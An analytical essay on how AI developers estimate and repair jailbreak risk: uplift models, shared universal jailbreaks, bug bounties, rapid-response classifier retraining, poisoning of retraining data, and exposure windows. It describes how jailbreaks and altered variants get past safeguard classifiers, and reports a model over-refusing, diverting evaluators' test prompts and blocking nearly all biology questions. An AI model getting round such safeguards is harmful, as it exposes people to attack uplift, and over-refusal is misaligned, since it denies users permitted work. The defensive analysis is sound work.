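A developer who knows how long a jailbreak takes to find still does not know how much harm will follow. Clymer and colleagues try to connect the two with a safety case, a structured argument that a hypothetical AI assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more expected harm than a chosen amount, which they call the threshold.

The developer has specialists write a representative set of harmful requests, which red-teamers may attempt in any order. It records their progress but does not ban their accounts, because constant bans would make the results erratic. Instead, it tells red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds time to their records. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks and open a new account. The developer combines the records into *E*(*r*), the time needed to evade safeguards for *r* requests,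 and treats it as a distribution because some people are faster than others.

The next step is an uplift model, which turns that time into expected harm per year:

*R* = *A* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*A* is the number of attempts novices make each year, where Clymer and colleagues count only efforts of more than two weeks. *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt. *f*(*t*) describes how long novices are willing to keep going, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. The integral averages the chance of success over novices with different amounts of patience.

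The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and again for the assistant with its safeguards. Tests of the unguarded model give *p*(*t*) for someone who faces no obstacles, and *E*(*r*) then shifts that curve to later times. The uplift is the difference:

*U* = *R*<sub>with guarded assistant</sub> − *R*<sub>without assistant</sub>

If *U* is below the threshold, the developer releases the assistant. Red-teamers keep working after the release, and the developer updates *E*(*r*) and the resulting risk estimate as they find new methods. If the estimate is on track to exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to strengthen its safeguards or restrict access.

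Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can compensate by choosing its numbers cautiously. They assume that novices make a fixed number of independent attempts a year, and that an attacker facing safeguards asks the same questions in the same order as he would without them, only more slowly. The argument works poorly for threats where an attacker needs only a few answers, since he could finish before the developer reacts.

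### Where sharing enters the safety case

Before release, the only public jailbreaks red-teamers can find are those made for other systems. The first estimate of *E*(*r*) therefore mostly describes people who have to develop their own jailbreaks.

After release, when someone posts a good method, red-teamers start using it as soon as they notice it, so they take less time to jailbreak the model and the estimated risk rises. The developer also offers a bounty for jailbreaks and buys them on black markets if a novice could afford them.

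Clymer and colleagues also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Novices who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. With the simulation's example values, expected harm passes the threshold three months after the jailbreak appears, because novices still have to carry out a long project. A developer that reacts within a month is therefore in time.

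The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. That is doubtful for a public post, which could encourage people who would not otherwise try. Because *R* is proportional to *A*, doubling the attempts would double the expected harm, and the three months would shrink.

### When only the first finder pays

An example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on who spends the time searching for a jailbreak. Suppose novices make 100 attempts a year. Each attempt needs 36 answers, which takes 72 days without safeguards, and half of the remaining novices give up every 60 days. Each novice who finishes has a 1% chance of causing serious harm. A novice can spend two hours a day getting past safeguards and would need 400 hours to find a universal jailbreak alone.

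| Situation | Length of project | Novices who last that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 72 days | 44% | 0.44 |
| Each novice finds his own jailbreak | 272 days | 4% | 0.04 |
| Shared jailbreak that takes three hours to adapt to each question | 126 days | 23% | 0.23 |
| Shared jailbreak that works unchanged after four hours' reading and practice | 74 days | 43% | 0.43 |

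The safeguards remove about nine-tenths of the risk if every novice has to find his own jailbreak, but only about 2% if one person posts a jailbreak that works unchanged and keeps working. The red-team result is 400 hours in both cases, but in the second case the novices don't have to spend that time searching. The person who finds the jailbreak may be a hobbyist who enjoys the challenge, so the patience of malicious novices, which the uplift model measures, no longer limits the search.

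If finding the jailbreak took a novice 800 hours instead of 400, a project that searched for its own would last 472 days, and its expected successes would fall about tenfold, to 0.004. With a posted jailbreak, expected successes would stay at 0.43, because the extra difficulty would only delay the post.

The length of that delay depends on the whole public's effort:

days until the first discovery ≈ hours of searching per discovery / hours the public spends per day

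If the public spends 100 hours a day searching and each discovery takes 470 hours, as in the earlier illustration, the first discovery would take about five days on average. If developers doubled the difficulty, it would take more than nine. Under the individual attacker model, the hours measure how much work each attacker has to do, while under the collective model they mainly measure how long the developer has before somebody finds a jailbreak.

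The developer can use that time to look for the same jailbreak. If its testers search for 20 hours a day while the public searches for 100, and everyone is equally skilled, the testers have a one in six chance of making the next discovery. More skilled testers have better odds, and paying bounty participants moves some of the public's hours to the developer's side. The testers' discovery protects people only if the developer's fix also stops the version the public would have found.

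A developer could make the safety case depend less on modeling attackers as individuals by estimating *E*(*r*) twice. One estimate would come, as now, from red-teamers who have to find a jailbreak. For the other, the developer would give a working jailbreak to people with no particular skill and measure how long they take to get each request answered. Clymer and colleagues already propose something similar for measuring how well a developer's repairs work. When jailbreaks are rare, their developer makes variations of one and gives them to several red-teamers instead of waiting for each person to find one. Using novices instead of red-teamers would show how much of the finder's effort a publicly posted jailbreak saves them.

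## Repairing safeguards after a jailbreak becomes public

To block a working jailbreak that somebody has posted, the developer has to learn of it, decide how urgent it is, produce similar examples, and retrain a classifier on them. The developer then has to check that the new classifier does not block too many harmless requests.

Developers need to repair safeguards after a jailbreak becomes public because a classifier works best on the kinds of attack it saw in training. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested Llama Guard, Meta's widely used classifier, on 100 harmful requests. It blocked 72% of the requests when they were written plainly. When the researchers rewrote them with three kinds of jailbreak that were new to the classifier, it blocked 50%, 20% and 12%.

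### Learning that a jailbreak exists

A developer can search its own conversation records for jailbreaks, as Anthropic does within limits set by privacy and data retention. Anthropic also pays contractors to watch forums and black markets. In May 2025 it began accepting reports from people who come across a universal jailbreak for biological threats on social media or a public forum (Anthropic, 2025). These reports can cover places the contractors don't know about or can't get into.

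Anthropic's bug bounty helps it estimate how many jailbreaks its monitoring misses. Participants use accounts on which Anthropic expects jailbreaks, so it can run its monitoring classifiers on those accounts and see how many successful attacks they catch. In June 2026 Anthropic said it was also setting up a team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. This matters most when repairs are quick, because a two-day weekend delay triples the total time for a one-day repair but adds only a fifth to a ten-day one.

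Software that flags unusual prompts cannot replace these sources. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the Chinese security company Sangfor updates a classifier it sells to other businesses. They tested the *AdaptiveGuard* detector, which flags prompts unlike its training data, on six new threats. It flagged 20% to 60% of the examples for four of them, including all three kinds of jailbreak, but missed the other two, which were new harmful topics in ordinary wording. Sangfor therefore relies on its staff to find new jailbreaks in customer feedback, their own red-teaming, research papers and security forums.

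### The bounty as a competing buyer

Someone who finds a universal jailbreak can sell it, and a bounty makes the developer one of the possible buyers. In 2025 Anthropic offered between $1,500 and $26,000, depending on the quality and breadth of the jailbreak. It estimated that a skilled red-teamer would need about 50 hours to find a good one, which comes to

$26,000 / 50 hours = $520 an hour

The top payment has since risen to $35,000, or $700 an hour on the same assumption, but only for someone who succeeds. If each success takes 470 hours of searching on average, as in the earlier illustration based on Anthropic's public challenge, a typical participant could expect to earn about $55 an hour in 2025 and $74 now. The bounty is therefore attractive mainly to people skilled enough to count on succeeding.

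A criminal seller can also sell the same jailbreak more than once, and ten buyers paying $3,000 each would bring in more than the 2025 bounty. However, each buyer could then submit the jailbreak to Anthropic and might earn up to $26,000 on a $3,000 purchase. The bounty thus makes it harder to sell a jailbreak widely and keep it secret, even if the original finder never considers reporting it.

Anthropic planned to look for black-market prices for universal jailbreaks, count its active red-teamers, and consider raising its payments if the jailbreaks turned out to be worth more elsewhere. Money is less likely to persuade people who post jailbreaks for recognition, especially since participants are not allowed to publish their work even after a repair.

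### Deciding how urgent a repair is

Developers cannot treat every report as an emergency. In its 2025 plan, Anthropic listed four factors that determine how it responds and how quickly:

1. whether the jailbreak is widely known
2. how well it preserves the model's capabilities and how universal it is
3. what resources each possible response would take
4. how much each response would affect legitimate users

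The company put public availability first, which makes sense under the collective attacker model. The developer can take time to test a careful repair if only a bounty participant knows the jailbreak, but once it is on a forum, every day of testing gives more people a chance to use it.

By June 2026 Anthropic was planning to respond faster to the most serious jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It planned to begin preliminary measures as soon as it confirmed the severity. Its draft severity scale lets raters give a jailbreak a higher level if Anthropic has no near-term way to fix it. A post sharing a jailbreak has more time to spread if the flaw takes months to repair.

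*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes similar criteria for the US government. One criterion, diffusion, covers how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak. It distinguishes between openly publishing a technique and openly publishing a complete prompt. This distinction helps in deciding how urgently to respond, because a novice can paste a prompt at once but has to work out how to apply a technique.

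### Generating variants and retraining

The simplest repair is to block the exact text of the posted prompt, but a user can get around that by rewording it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that developers now use to block similar prompts as well. They had seen even strong new defenses fail publicly within hours of release, and suggested that developers learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than try to build a system that resists every jailbreak.

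The method starts with one observed jailbreak. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and then writes many imitations of it, each aimed at a different harmful request. The researchers call this step proliferation. The developer then retrains its classifier on the original, the imitations and ordinary harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six known kinds of jailbreak on three models, each guarded by an input classifier. They generated 1,000 imitations of each kind and compared five ways of using them. They then attacked the repaired systems with new jailbreaks of the same kinds and with altered versions, such as ones with an extra layer of disguise. The altered versions simulated attackers adjusting a jailbreak after it stops working.

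Retraining the classifier gave the best results. After it had seen a single example of each kind of jailbreak, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for jailbreaks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for altered versions. A jailbreak that had worked half the time would then work about once in 480 attempts if unchanged and about once in 30 if altered. Someone who only copied the post would probably give up, but a persistent person who knew how to alter the jailbreak might not.

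The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed examples alone, jailbreaks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% when they included all the imitations. Another of the five methods had a language model write text patterns to filter out the jailbreaks, which worked well against jailbreaks of the same kind but much less well against altered ones.

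These results measure only the repair. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer can recognise a jailbroken answer after sending it and that its staff can act promptly. They also warned that attackers who know how a developer responds may design jailbreaks to exploit the method.

### Later tests of the method

Anthropic tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from its own red-teaming. It trained a classifier on imitations of the earlier half and tested it on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. Splitting the data by date is more realistic than splitting it randomly, because a developer has to use old attacks to prepare for new ones. But the red-teamers wrote the later prompts against the old classifier, so the test does not measure how well they would have done had they been able to adapt to the new one.

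Between April and June 2026, Sangfor found 15 new threats to its commercial product through customer traffic and other sources. Some were jailbreaks, and others were harmful subjects that the classifier did not cover. According to Ming and colleagues, several of whom worked at Sangfor, the automated system handled 14 of them. Before that, staff had handled at most three or four a month. The exception was an attack in a language with little training text. The models that write the training examples are weak in such languages, so the examples were poor, and staff took over after two failed attempts.

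The Sangfor team also measured how far a repair carries over to other examples of the same technique. They used a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a classifier for catching harmful requests and penalises it for blocking harmless ones. In one round of retraining against a kind of disguise, the score rose from 69 to 97 on customer traffic and from 77 to 92 on a separate set of attacks that the team reproduced from published research on the same technique. As in the tests by Peng and colleagues, the repair also helped with unfamiliar versions of the technique, but less.

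Some researchers try to find jailbreaks before anyone reports them. *DARWIN* (2026) continually trains a classifier on new jailbreaks that software generates. The classifier caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe content on nine benchmarks. If such software finds a jailbreak before the public does, there may be no exposure window for it, but it is hard to tell from benchmark results how often that would happen.

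Attackers can target the repair process itself. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rapid Poison* that someone who submits jailbreaks can corrupt the retraining data, so that the new classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones. For this reason, Ming and colleagues have a person confirm each new threat, although automatic confirmation would be faster.

### Checking for wrongly blocked requests

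Developers have to check a repair against harmless requests, especially those that resemble the jailbreak or share its subject, because a classifier could stop every jailbreak by blocking everything. After Anthropic retrained its classifier on imitation jailbreaks, it wrongly blocked 21.5% of the questions on a graduate-level biology test, up from 17.9%. The company attributed this to heavier blocking of general biology content, and expected that adding more harmless advanced biology questions to the training data would help.

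For each new jailbreak, Ming and colleagues' system generates roughly as many harmless examples as harmful ones in the same style, so that the classifier does not learn to treat the style as proof of bad intent. The system releases a new version without further work only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any earlier one. Retraining this way can make the classifier more accurate on both harmless and harmful requests. In a test of role-play prompts, Sangfor's original classifier blocked 67% of harmless requests, while the retrained one blocked 1.7% and caught slightly more of the harmful ones.

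After the dispute over Amazon's finding, Anthropic repaired the safeguards on a much larger service, Claude Fable 5, by training a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. But the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users receive a notice when this happens.

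Anthropic published no figure for how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit. The safeguards were already strict. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 before its suspension, because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one test, ProgramBench, the diversion rate was 100%. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. Tests on altered versions, like those that Peng and colleagues ran, would be needed to show how much of the weakness remains.

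Undoing excessive blocking can take longer than introducing it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) describes the company's several weeks of work to narrow the block. Anthropic rewrote the rules that define permitted and blocked content, asked experts to comment, generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, Fable 5 diverted about 85% fewer biology questions to a weaker model, but it still diverts professional questions in fields such as virology.

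### How long a repair takes

In its 2025 test, Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new classifier and one or two hours to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. Sangfor's staff spend about two hours confirming a threat and collecting examples. Its software then takes about five hours to write training data, three to check it and six to retrain the classifier, for a total of about 16 hours. Some repairs need another eight hours of training. Ming and colleagues compare this with 40 to 90 hours when staff did the work by hand.

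In its plan, Anthropic expected that it could often adjust its classifiers in 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might require new kinds of defense and take weeks to months to address. Some repairs took longer than it had hoped.

These times can be compared with the company's forecast that a highly effective public universal jailbreak would be available on one day in every five to ten, or less. If such jailbreaks appear every *T* days on average and each works for *W* days, with no overlap, one is available for this share of the time:

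share of days = *W* / *T*

The forecast holds only if new jailbreaks appear no more than once every 50 to 100 days when each lasts ten days, or once every five to ten days when each lasts one day. A developer that repairs its safeguards faster can tolerate more frequent discoveries, as long as it counts both the days before it learned of each jailbreak and the days it spent on the repair.

The Fable 5 case does not fit this timetable neatly. The US government lifted its restrictions 18 days after imposing them, but those days included a joint review of Amazon's report as well as the retraining. The public could not use the jailbreak during that time because the model was offline. Shutting down a model ends the exposure faster than any retraining can, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the model legitimately.

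### How many people a window reaches

Suppose a posted jailbreak attracts 50 new users a day until the developer repairs the safeguard. With a one-day window, 50 people get to use it. With a ten-day window, 500 do. If *u* is the number of new users a day and *W* the length of the window in days, then

people reached = *u* × *W*

The total amount of use grows faster than the number of people, because those who arrive early can keep using the jailbreak until the repair. If people arrive at a steady rate, each has it for half the window on average:

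days of use = *u* × *W*<sup>2</sup> / 2

That comes to 25 days of use for the one-day window and 2,500 for the ten-day window, so a repair that takes ten times as long gives attackers a hundred times as much use.

Real posts do not spread so evenly. If half of a jailbreak's eventual users read the post on the first day, even a one-day repair comes too late to keep it from them. A jailbreak shared in a closed group may gain few users a day but last much longer. At two new users a day, it would take 250 days to reach the 500 people that the public post reaches in ten, but the early members would have it for most of that time. Most people who try a posted jailbreak have no plan to harm anyone, so these numbers count people with access rather than attackers.

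### Why the length of the harmful task matters

Someone can finish a harmful task only if the jailbreak lasts long enough after he finds it. If the task needs *L* days of help from the model, the number of people who have enough time is

people with enough time = *u* × (*W* − *L*)

or zero if the window is shorter than the task. The table uses 50 new users a day and compares two invented tasks. One is a cyberattack for which the attacker needs the model for two days. The other is the earlier example of a weapons project with 36 questions, which takes 72 days.

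| Length of window | People reached | Enough time for a two-day cyberattack | Enough time for a 72-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 days | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| 100 days | 5,000 | 4,900 | 1,400 |

A ten-day repair interrupts everyone who needs weeks of guidance, but it leaves 400 people enough time to carry out the cyberattack. Anthropic wrote its repair timetable of 1 to 10 days for weapons projects, which it assumed would take weeks to months. Its 2026 plan to act immediately on the worst hacking jailbreaks suggests that it considers ten days too long for those.

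Peng and colleagues made the same point when they proposed rapid response. It works best when each failure does limited harm and an attacker needs sustained help, because the developer can then act before much harm is done. They thought it might be inadequate on its own if a single answer could cause serious harm. In that case, all 50 people in the first row could get what they wanted, and a few would even if the window were only one hour.

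An interrupted project may also resume when someone posts another jailbreak, so how much repairs slow an attacker down depends on how often new jailbreaks appear.

### What a repair leaves open

Blocking a posted prompt does not remove the mechanism that made it work. The 15-fold reduction for altered jailbreaks is large but far smaller than the 240-fold reduction for unaltered ones, and a skilled person can keep making changes until one works. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that some attacks would probably get around retrained classifiers and require a different kind of protection. It also expected repairs to build on one another, because training against one category of jailbreak can help against others that the classifier has never seen. If that holds, attackers will find each new variation harder to produce. Anthropic made a deeper repair when it redesigned its classifiers after red-teamers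 found weaknesses in earlier ones, but such work takes much longer than retraining.

A repair by one developer also doesn't protect other developers' models. The post stays online after the repair, and readers can try the jailbreak on other models. Rich Barton-Cooper's prompt worked on models from several companies, so each company would have had to learn about it and repair its own safeguards. CNAS proposes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each one with its variants, and test it on models across the industry. The government would then know which developers still had to act. It might also have found out sooner that other models could produce what Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5.

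Banning accounts removes users but leaves the technique available. If 50 new users a day arrive from a forum post, a developer that bans 50 a day only keeps their number from growing. Someone who loses an account can also pass the jailbreak to a friend. Bans work better against an attacker with a private jailbreak, since nobody takes his place. They can also interrupt a long project before the developer has found a repair.

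None of these measures affects the copies of open-weight models that people already have. The same would be true of a hosted model if someone stole and distributed its weights.

When a model can't be repaired, people can still protect its likely targets. CNAS suggests that if a jailbreak enables many more people to carry out cyberattacks, the government could help secure the computer systems they are most likely to attack. This would also protect against attackers who never needed the jailbreak, but each system's owner would have to make the changes separately, while the developer of a hosted model can repair it for all users at once.
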